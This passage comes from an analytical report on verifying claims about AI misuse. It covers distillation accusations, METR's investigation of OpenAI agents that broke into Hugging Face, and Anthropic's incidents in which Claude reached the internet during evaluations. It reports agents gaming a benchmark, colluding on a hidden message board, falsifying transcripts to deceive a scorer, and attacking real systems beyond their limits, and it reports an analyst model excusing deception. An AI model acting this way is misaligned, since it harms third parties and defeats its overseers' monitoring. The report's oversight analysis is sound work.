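None of these versions seems to count the work of building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part and "human intensive". If Claude carries out 85 of an attack's 100 steps, the figure is 85% whether the hackers spent a weekend or half a year building the framework. Anyone judging whether amateurs could do the same would need to know how long that took. Graham's preliminary estimate, that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one operator, also leaves out this work.

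The hackers were probably in China. State sponsorship is plausible, and Anthropic may have excellent private evidence for it, but the public evidence fits a contractor or a freelance group almost as well.

Anthropic's claim that this was the first such case is the hardest to test. The company carefully called it the first *documented* case, and other developers may have seen similar campaigns without disclosing them. Graham also conceded that the hackers used no fundamentally new techniques. The new element was the use of AI to carry them out.

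### Repetition without corroboration

The victims and the companies that received the indicators could corroborate Anthropic's account. A company that searched its records and found a match could say so without publishing anything sensitive. Anthropic named neither group in its report or its testimony. At the hearing, Royal Hansen, Google's vice president for security engineering, spoke of "the attack described by Anthropic", and most people who discuss the attack are relying on that description.

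The details have changed as others have repeated them. CyberScoop wrote that, by Anthropic's account, the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations. In fact, most of the attempts had failed. *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Lee's commentary on the hearing, written for the training company SANS, described "approximately 30 US targets", but Graham had spoken of foreign governments and global companies. At the hearing itself, one congressman called the campaign an attack by the Chinese government "against our country". Malpedia's *GTG-1002*, an entry in a catalogue of malware and hacking groups, describes the campaign as lasting 18 months and focusing on military and energy data. Neither detail is in Anthropic's report. The entry links no malware to the group.

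China has rejected the accusation, according to an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, but the denial does little to show whether the accusation is true.

### Two claims that outsiders corrected

Two other claims about AI and hacking in 2025 did not hold up. Both concerned ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until someone pays.

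In August the Slovak vendor ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock. The program used a freely available OpenAI model to write its attack scripts as it ran. ESET had found it on VirusTotal. The company said it had not seen PromptLock in a real attack and that the program might be a proof of concept. Researchers at New York University had in fact written it as a proof of concept for a study and uploaded it while testing, and ESET updated its account within days. CyberScoop later compared the NYU prototype with GTG-1002's framework because both automated large parts of an attack in a similar way.

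ESET was right about how the program worked, and its caution about real attacks was justified. But people took "first AI-powered ransomware" to be news about criminals, when the program came from a university laboratory.

The second claim was much worse. Researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and Safe Security, a company that sells tools for managing cyber risk, wrote in a working paper that 80% of ransomware attacks used AI. Beaumont, who follows ransomware groups closely, objected that the paper described almost every major group as using AI and gave no evidence. MIT withdrew the paper after the criticism. The paper's wording didn't support the claim either, since it attributed about 80% of attacks to groups that used AI. A group that once used a chatbot to polish a ransom note may have carried out its other attacks without AI.

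Outsiders could correct both claims because they had their own evidence. NYU had written the program, and many researchers watch ransomware gangs. Outsiders could correct CrowdStrike's howitzer figure for the same reason. Only Anthropic and the hackers have the GTG-1002 conversations, so the lack of corrections is weak evidence that Anthropic's account is accurate.

### What Anthropic published in September 2026

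Outsiders can check much more of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. For several of the hacking groups, it lists indicators such as the attackers' internet addresses, along with the names of their malware and their online aliases. Anthropic also published the web domains, a server address and the app names used by a Chinese studio whose dating apps passed off Claude as real people, all of which anyone can look for.

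Some cases also have support from outside the company. Anthropic began investigating a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that tracks the Russian mercenary group. The project also independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. In another case, Russian-speaking hackers attacked Ukrainian and European governments, partly by tampering with hotel Wi-Fi, a method Microsoft had described in July 2026. Anthropic called its attribution "consistent with" public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29. This modest wording doesn't make clear how much of the attribution came from Anthropic's evidence and how much from the earlier reports.

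Anthropic was also more careful about sponsors. It traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, but said it couldn't confirm who had paid for the articles and had found no evidence that any government directed them. It described a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, probably in the city of Changsha, who collected material "aligned with state intelligence priorities". Two of them were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job at a Chinese security company. Anthropic called the operation espionage but didn't name a state sponsor.

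This case makes the GTG-1002 attribution look a little weaker. From a distance, the Changsha group would also have looked like well-organised people in China collecting what the Chinese state wants. Anthropic now thinks sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation, because AI lets individuals do what used to take a team. In 2025 it described GTG-1002 as "well-resourced" and "professionally coordinated", which many readers would have taken as signs of state involvement.

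Anthropic acknowledges that it chose these cases because they were notable, so you can't tell from them how common such misuse is. A separate Anthropic analysis is more useful for that. It covers 832 accounts the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking, though it includes only people Anthropic caught.

Press coverage again went further than the original claims. Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations that the Russian-speaking hackers targeted, including some that appeared only in the hackers' planning or reconnaissance. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* said the campaign "hit" more than 20.

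### The accusations of model copying

The September report also has a long section on distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. Anthropic objects when a competitor uses fake accounts to distil Claude covertly and on a large scale. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so Chinese companies that want it have to go through intermediaries.

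Anthropic has made these accusations three times in 2026, with rapidly growing numbers. An "exchange" is one request to Claude and its reply.

| When and where | Accused | Claimed scale |
|---|---|---|
| February, blog post | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts |
| June, letter to US senators | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts, April to June |
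| September, threat report | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| September, threat report | Moonshot AI | Over 23 million, May to July |
| September, threat report | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| September, threat report | Zhipu | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| September, threat report | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
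| September, threat report | SenseTime and MiniMax | No figure |

The February numbers come from a blog post that Fortune (2026) quotes. Fortune reported that the labs had allegedly broken "corporate law", but the passage it quotes mentions only Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions. The June numbers come from Constantin (2026), *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*.

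The two figures for Alibaba are difficult to reconcile. They cover overlapping periods, so at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges weren't in the June letter's count. At the peak rate in the September report, nearly 3 million a day, those would take more than 40 days. The letter became public on June 24, 37 days before the end of July. Traffic close to the peak for most of the summer could explain the difference if the letter's count stopped early in June. More likely, Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba some traffic that it had missed or hadn't yet linked to the company. That would be a normal part of an investigation, but Anthropic didn't explain the difference.

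A count of exchanges also measures how much somebody used Claude, not how much they copied. Over ten days in June, Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu, and counted 770,609 passing through a system for cleaning up Claude's reasoning so that Zhipu could train on it. Zhipu also used Claude to grade other models' answers and write training tasks. Anthropic says Alibaba used it to help build internal software as well. All of this may break Anthropic's rules, but some of it is closer to using Claude for work without permission than to copying it.

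### What account data can show

Anthropic's best evidence is probably the pattern of requests. It found that Alibaba's system added the same instruction to each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Thousands of unrelated customers would not behave like that, so the pattern is strong evidence of a single organised operation.

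Anthropic normally hides Claude's full reasoning and returns a coded reference to it, which its own servers can look up later. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Someone who does this on a large scale is almost certainly trying to harvest the reasoning.

Connecting an operation to a company is harder. The accused labs mostly reached Claude through proxy services, which open accounts under false names and resell access. An account therefore identifies only the proxy, much as a hop point in the APT1 case identified only a hijacked computer. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Unless Anthropic separated the traffic request by request, some of the 151 million exchanges it attributed to Alibaba may have come from someone else.

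Resold access is also very common in China. According to a committee report summarised by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, resellers' customers include Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and two leading universities. Individuals can buy access on Taobao, a shopping site, where top listings showed 50,000 transactions. An Alibaba engineer who pastes company code into a resold account would leave traces of Alibaba in Anthropic's logs even if no manager knew.

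Anthropic could trace requests beyond the proxy if they contained internal code, project names or employees' details. They probably did, since Anthropic described the labs' software in some detail. It attributes the campaigns to specific labs with "high confidence", but the distillation section doesn't list indicators or explain which clues led to which company. In Lin's terms, Anthropic has shown a good deal about the machines and has probably identified some of the people, but it is asking readers to trust it about the sponsor.

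The evidence also varies from one lab to another. Anthropic accused MiniMax of secretly owning a proxy service that offers American models and no Chinese ones, and took this as a sign that MiniMax had set it up to harvest training data. That may be true, but reselling Claude to people who can't buy it directly is also profitable. Anthropic suggested that Xiaomi may have offered a free trial of its own model to collect conversations to replay through Claude, because most of the replaying began as the trial was ending. This argument relies on timing and is about as weak as CVERC's arguments from the dates of American defence contracts.

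Anthropic could see even less of what happened to the data afterwards. Anthropic stated that Alibaba used the transcripts to improve three versions of its Qwen models. It may have seen this in Alibaba's requests for help with training, but the training happened on Alibaba's computers. For Zhipu, Anthropic wrote only that the company "likely" used the outputs in training.

### What the accused have answered

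The companies said little when the first two accusations appeared. TechInformed reported that none of the three labs had responded by the time it published its story in February. In June, Alibaba had not replied to the state-run Global Times by its deadline (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). This silence isn't an admission, because a company with nothing to hide might still prefer not to discuss its training methods.

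Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, told the Global Times that the accusation was a "kick away the ladder" tactic driven by anxiety about losing American dominance. He also said distillation is common across the industry, and Anthropic agrees. His arguments concern Anthropic's motives and whether distillation is wrong, and they don't answer the claim that Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts. Tian may also have had an interest in the dispute, since Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later.

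In the week of the September report, three US agencies also accused Chinese AI companies of systematically distilling American models, according to CyberScoop. The two accusations could rest partly on the same evidence, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, though the agencies may also have had independent intelligence.

### Anthropic's stake in the story

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and customers may think less of Qwen, Kimi (Moonshot's model) and DeepSeek if they believe these models owe their abilities to Claude. The September report would also worry these models' users. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own, exposing passwords and police surveillance data.

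Anthropic's policy interest is just as clear. In his testimony about GTG-1002, Graham urged Congress to keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. He argued that the hackers had used an American model because those restrictions had held Chinese developers back. Anthropic made its June accusation in a letter to senators that Reuters saw, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Claims of copying help supporters of chip controls explain how Chinese models got so good without the chips. If Chinese developers copied American models, the controls look more effective and the case for new rules against distillation gets stronger.

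These interests are a reason to be careful with claims that flatter Anthropic and that nobody else can check. For example, Anthropic says Zhipu gave up on Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, because its safeguards were too strong. It says Zhipu moved instead to an older Claude model and to another American developer's leading model, whose safeguards Zhipu's employees supposedly judged to be weaker. This might be true, since Anthropic could have read the employees' reasoning in their requests, but it is also what a company would like its customers and regulators to hear.

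On the other hand, in alleging that one company got 151 million exchanges past its defences in three months, Anthropic also had to admit a weakness in those defences. A developer that markets itself on safety and security doesn't gain much from that admission, so the basic claim of large-scale unauthorised use is fairly credible.

Outsiders could most easily test the accusation that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed requests to Claude. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's customers in one ten-day period. Those customers have their own copies of the requests and answers. If they shared these records, Anthropic could match them against its logs in front of an independent examiner, and Moonshot could show which model had produced the answers.

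## What could outsiders verify when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit known software flaws, and it had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Many of the tasks were impossible. Some agents found a way to exchange messages, started working together on ways to cheat, and attacked Hugging Face to try to learn how the test was scored.

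OpenAI owned the attacking agents, held most of the records and ran the main investigation. It also let three outsiders investigate. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Almost all the evidence for these estimates came from OpenAI.

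### Who held which evidence

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. According to the forensic software company ElcomSoft, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI agent had been inside its systems, but not which model it was or who was running it. OpenAI answered both questions five days later.

OpenAI came forward as the agents' owner, so nobody had to infer the attacker's identity from traces. It had as little reason to invent this as Binance had to invent the theft it suffered. It is therefore about as certain as such things get that the attack happened and that OpenAI's agents carried it out. Outsiders have a harder time checking what the agents were trying to do, how they organised themselves and whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

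| Who | Evidence of its own | What it had to get from others |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its servers and access records | The agents' instructions, reasoning and messages |
| OpenAI | The agents' transcripts, the message board, the models and their training | Records from inside Hugging Face |
| METR and Redwood | None from the incident itself | Everything |

A transcript records one agent's run, including its actions and written reasoning. Other companies had some evidence too. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI said it worked with CrowdStrike, and that Hugging Face said outside forensic specialists had helped it. The agents had also used a machine that someone was renting from the cloud company Modal.

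The records of Hugging Face and OpenAI overlap in a few places, which allows some checking. For example, Hugging Face reported that it shut the agents out on July 13, and METR found agents in OpenAI's transcripts losing their access that day. But METR mostly studied the agents' behaviour, and it relied on the two companies' own timelines for some technical details of the break-in.

Redwood's involvement doesn't add a second investigation, because its researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, was working under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), published on Redwood's site a day after the joint report, summarises that report, so the two publications count as one source.

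### The terms of access

AI executives were soon calling for more detail. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that OpenAI had promised a technical report, while its president, Greg Brockman, was telling journalists that the company was still investigating. OpenAI reached its agreement with METR on July 29. As METR describes them, the terms and working conditions were:

- **Time:** two days on OpenAI's premises, which OpenAI later extended to six days over three visits.
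- **Questions:** seven, agreed in advance.
- **Period:** June 26 to July 13, 2026, chosen by OpenAI.
- **Data:** whatever OpenAI supplied. The investigators could ask for more but couldn't search its systems themselves. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.
- **Models:** no access to the main model involved.
- **Publication:** METR could describe the scope and terms in general. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.
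- **Money:** no payment, but free credits for running OpenAI's models, of which the investigators used about $400,000 worth.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that METR could only read what the model had done and couldn't test how it would behave under different conditions.

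OpenAI used its right to redact METR's report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed thirty quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed details about how it had trained and used the research model. Still, METR said at the top of the report that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

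Readers have to take METR's word for that, but METR has said the opposite about another company. It disclosed on the first page of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's declaration about OpenAI would be worth much less if it made the same declaration in every report.

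### The questions OpenAI and METR left out

On July 28, the day before the agreement, METR published a post on how outsiders should investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to have broad access, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse training data. METR had also documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

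Six of the seven agreed questions resemble ones in that post. They ask which models were involved, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid what they were doing, and whether they worked together. METR lists three topics from the post that the investigation did not cover:

- whether the misbehaviour was part of a broader pattern of similar incidents;
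- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to address it.

OpenAI asked for the seventh question, which was whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. METR's answer was essentially yes. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and an agent with an impossible task has every reason to look for a way to cheat. This is useful to know, but the choice of questions produces a lopsided explanation. A reader learns how the test encouraged the agents to misbehave and nothing about how OpenAI's training did. (That needn't have been deliberate. Three people could hardly have investigated the training of a frontier model in six days.)

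The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. METR didn't examine whether the agents had used the message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. It also didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report, which it didn't see before publication.

OpenAI said it chose June 26 because an agent first gained administrator access that day to the internal software system that the agents later used for messaging, and July 13 because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. METR's evidence supported the July 13 date, but METR couldn't confirm the June 26 date and saw very little from before July. OpenAI had replaced the internal system on July 6, after a security investigation, and said this wiped the messages that agents had left there. It shared one transcript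 from before then and assured METR that nothing critical to the incident had happened in between.

The period also excludes events that OpenAI itself has described. At Black Hat, a security conference, OpenAI said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after July 13. Someone who read only METR's report could learn a lot about six days in July without learning whether the attack was a freak event.

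METR also couldn't explain one event inside the period. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that its analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR's guess was that some outside process had killed them. If a person at OpenAI did it, that would help establish whether OpenAI noticed the breach before or after Hugging Face did, which *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the American think tank IAPS, says Congress should ask. If a scheduled job happened to end, the stoppage would not be evidence of who knew. OpenAI's records might settle the matter, but its handling of the incident was outside the scope of METR's analysis.

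### How complete were the records?

When METR arrived, OpenAI gave it about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the message board. METR asked for more, and by the end of the first visit it had roughly 285 transcripts and about 1.2 million entries from the board. Agents split large files across many entries, so the entries made up a little over 70,000 messages and files. The full set of entries arrived late on the last day.

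OpenAI had picked the 285 transcripts by searching for terms connected with the intrusion, such as the flaws the agents exploited and Hugging Face's web address. That's a reasonable way to find the worst behaviour quickly, but it produces a biased sample. The sample might miss an agent that organised the others without mentioning Hugging Face, or one that attacked in a way OpenAI hadn't thought to search for. An estimate from these transcripts of how many of the board's users had joined the attack would probably be too high.

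METR measured the gap by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face. METR traced only three of these to agents in the 285 transcripts, and OpenAI, searching more thoroughly, traced six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages clearly related to the attack. It traced 25% of them and estimated the true share at about 30%, allowing for missed matches. So the first set of transcripts lacked around 70% of the relevant activity.

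On August 3, METR had asked for broader data but said it was willing to publish without them if it could describe what was missing. OpenAI at first chose to proceed without the broader data because assembling everything would have taken much longer. On August 12, it offered METR a third visit with a more complete set of 1,196 transcripts from the test that contained the board's address, whether or not they involved Hugging Face. This set overlapped with the earlier one, and together they came to about 1,300 transcripts.

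METR drew another 100 messages and ran the test again. It found the exact action that had produced 93 of them and linked six more to an agent or to a program an agent had written, leaving one unexplained. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. If the true share were only 95%, a sample of 100 would have at most one unexplained message less than 4% of the time. Many transcripts were missing pieces, so METR estimated that it could read a bit over 90% of the activity.

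This test is probably the best verification in the investigation, because it compares two records created by different processes. If OpenAI had held back the transcripts of its worst-behaved agents, their messages would still have been on the board without matching transcripts. But OpenAI supplied both records, so it could in principle have removed an agent from both. Agents also communicated in other places, though METR believes they did so much less, and an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would show up in neither record. Hugging Face could look for such agents by checking its own logs for intrusions that match none of the transcripts.

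The extra visits changed METR's understanding of the incident as well as the percentages. METR learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified some of the transcripts. It also found that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a stage of one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the cheating. METR would have missed both facts if it had published after the two days OpenAI originally planned.

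### Falsified transcripts and a compromised analyst

Some agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one that had run, or output that the command hadn't produced. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The agents mistakenly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, and METR found little sign that they were trying to fool people.

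All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests. In one, the output was the word "SPOOFTEST". But more skilful ones would be harder to notice, as with the forged clue in Olympic Destroyer. METR argued there is a big gap between crude tests and tampering that leaves no trace, so if agents had learned to do the latter, it would expect to have seen some attempts in between. This is plausible, and agents tended to post their discoveries on the board, where a breakthrough would have been hard to miss. However, METR admits that it didn't search the board thoroughly for one.

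Agents could also have altered the board itself. OpenAI copied it on July 20, but by July 19 agents had administrator access that might have let them delete or edit messages. METR saw agents try and fail to delete messages earlier, and thinks it unlikely that anyone changed the board much, but METR had no transcripts from those later days to check.

A larger problem was that the three people gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They couldn't have read the transcripts themselves in six days, because the transcripts were, by Semafor's comparison, as long as about 10,000 novels.

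One Sol agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also judged the agents it was studying too leniently. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second Sol agent to review the case, the second agent suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, partly because the attacker had got approval from other agents on the message board.

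METR didn't catch Sol lying, but said it wasn't confident it would have. Using a competitor's model would have reduced the risk of an undetected lie, though OpenAI would presumably have objected to sharing its transcripts.

Some findings depend on Sol more than others. The number of messages on the board comes mostly from sorting and counting text, which is easy to repeat. The estimate that 700 agents joined the attack depends on Sol's classification of what each agent was doing, but the attack was conspicuous and Hugging Face saw its effects. METR's finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is much less reliable, because it comes from Sol's searches for deception, and Sol had already shown that it could overlook or excuse deception. METR gave this warning itself, but people who repeat the finding may well leave the warning out.

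### Was the investigation independent?

In a footnote, METR wrote that it depends on good working relationships with AI companies and knew that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in again. It admitted that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" as it drafted, edited and negotiated redactions, but stood by its substantive claims.

METR didn't say which judgment calls it meant, but they probably affected tone and emphasis more than numbers. OpenAI sent comments four times between August 2 and August 24, and in response METR made corrections and changed structure, emphasis and tone. METR also praised OpenAI for the access and said the exercise set "an excellent precedent". The praise may be deserved, but that footnote makes it hard to know how much weight to give it.

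Critics accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. They wanted something closer to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes without needing an airline's permission. No such body exists for AI. IAPS thinks existing laws in California, Illinois and New York are unlikely to compel answers about this incident, which probably falls below their reporting thresholds, so what the public learns depends on what companies volunteer.

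The investigation arguably revealed far more than OpenAI would have on its own. OpenAI's 37-page report and METR's 91-page report came out together on August 26, according to Fortune (2026). The software developer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's report mostly repeated the company's Black Hat talk, while METR's contained many new details, especially the number of agents involved.

METR also changed the public account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. ElcomSoft, for instance, had described an agent looking for the answers to a test. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the answers but wrongly expected the scorer to reject them. Preventing agents from studying a scorer in order to deceive it requires rather different precautions from preventing them from stealing answers.

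The critics seem right that this was not an independent investigation of the incident. OpenAI chose the dates, helped to choose the questions, supplied the data and could remove text from the report. Within those limits, METR tested the data and found a serious gap, which OpenAI then mostly filled. The report is good evidence about what the agents did from July 7 to July 13, but it is no evidence that OpenAI handled the incident well.

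### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking exercises and broken into the real systems of three organisations. In September it disclosed a fourth incident and withdrew part of its explanation for the first three.

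Anthropic had missed the fourth because its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, left out some in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found these in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, so the outside investigation led to a correction before METR published anything. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This turned up nothing else of similar severity, but outsiders can't yet check that result.

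All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by Claude, because Claude kept referring to the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. In September Anthropic conceded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

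Anthropic had changed its mind after running experiments. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic restarted the model from various points in that transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but generally attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

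METR could not run such experiments on OpenAI's research model. It based its account of why the OpenAI agents acted as they did mainly on their written reasoning, messages and actions, which is similar to the evidence that misled Anthropic in July. METR's account is probably more reliable than Anthropic's first one, because METR had many more agents to compare and they wrote to one another as well as to themselves. But it could still need a similar revision.

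Outsiders had independent evidence of one of Anthropic's incidents, because Mythos 5 had put its package in a public software library. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, reports that a man called Boyd correctly identified the package. Boyd posted his finding on September 6 in an online group that looks for traces of AI agents, and said he had written it up about a month earlier. Nobody could do the same with OpenAI's message board, which was on the company's own systems.

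Anthropic has since published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can test its interpretation of that incident. It has been less open elsewhere. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter of September 2 that Anthropic had not released the logs he requested or told him how often the models it uses internally had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year. METR's investigation of OpenAI left out much the same question about a broader pattern.

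In another case, the outsider had the records first. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing Mythos 5's hacking abilities when the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI published its own report on August 4. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on October 23, alongside another report by AISI. AISI had run the tests, so it didn't have to ask the developer for transcripts. But it had a stake in how the incident was described, because it had deliberately given the model internet access.

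Anthropic agreed to better terms with METR for its four incidents than OpenAI had. METR gets eight weeks, which the two sides can extend, and can see transcripts from outside the incident dates. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. These terms would let METR look for a broader pattern and perhaps check whether the search of 481 million transcripts missed anything.

METR does not appear to have published the results by early December 2026. Its home page features its OpenAI investigation and its November assessment of Anthropic's research, but nothing on the four incidents. Eight weeks from the September announcement would have ended in November, so METR may have started later, taken an extension or still be working through redactions. METR has meanwhile become closer to Anthropic, which announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that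 a METR team was getting "employee-like access" to assess the company's risks.

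## How independent are AI evaluators?

METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's agents and now has a team inside Anthropic, doesn't belong to either company. But a developer can still influence an evaluator by paying it, deciding whether to give it access again, or offering its staff jobs. The evaluator's donors may also hold shares in the developer. An evaluator might soften a finding to keep its access, but it might also stress a danger to attract donors and headlines.

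### Who pays the auditor

METR is funded by donations. It says on its website that it has accepted no funding from AI companies and that it can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It does accept free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models. In a hostile newsletter post, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell and that the ones METR receives are worth millions of dollars.

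How much the free tokens matter depends on how METR uses them. The $400,000 worth it used at OpenAI went into investigating the company, so METR itself gained little. But METR also uses free tokens that it would otherwise have to buy for its general research and engineering, and a company could end that subsidy after an unwelcome report.

The best experimental evidence on whether payment changes what auditors report comes from pollution auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Many plants in the state had to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose the client.

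The trial covered 473 plants. For 233 of them, selected at random, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor instead of letting the plant choose one, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent technical staff repeated the measurements at some of the plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants were breaking the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%, so auditors had reported at most about one violator in eight. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The same auditors behaved differently under the two systems, so the difference wasn't due to honest firms ending up in one group. Plants under the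 new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

This is strong evidence that auditors whom a company chooses and pays can be badly wrong in the company's favour. It is weaker evidence about payment alone, because the researchers changed several things at once, and the repeat measurements may have accounted for most of the effect.

The trial also applies only partly to AI evaluators. METR isn't a commercial firm that depends on fees from the companies it assesses, and it has a reputation for frankness to protect. But Anthropic and OpenAI chose METR, much as the plants chose their auditors, and they can choose another evaluator next time. Random assignment would remove that power, but it worked in Gujarat because the law required an audit. An AI company that has only promised to hire an auditor might refuse one it didn't pick.

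Repeat measurements would be harder to copy in AI evaluation. Two competent teams measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers, but they may disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its users without either having done anything wrong. This makes it much easier for an evaluator to be lenient or alarmist without anyone noticing. Evaluators could still repeat the parts that involve counting, such as METR's tracing of messages to the agents that wrote them.

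### The evaluators' own rules

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an evaluation to count as independent. METR has used the AEF-1 checklist in published reports. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critique, quotes the standard's main provisions on conflicts of interest. AEF-1 rules out "organizational or financial control" of the evaluator by the company it assesses. For most other ties, the evaluator has to disclose potential conflicts. For example, an evaluator partly owned by a competitor of that company has to disclose the stake but can still do the work.

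The forum followed this with an open letter on September 18, 2026, days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other AI executives had called for putting outside evaluators inside their companies. More than 100 people signed it, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

1. **Independence.** Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it. No payment or reward may depend on what it finds. The evaluator keeps full editorial control, and discloses and reduces other conflicts.
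2. **Several views.** Companies should take in more than one evaluation organisation and let them say publicly where they disagree.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should disclose their methods, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Companies may redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and only for a limited time.
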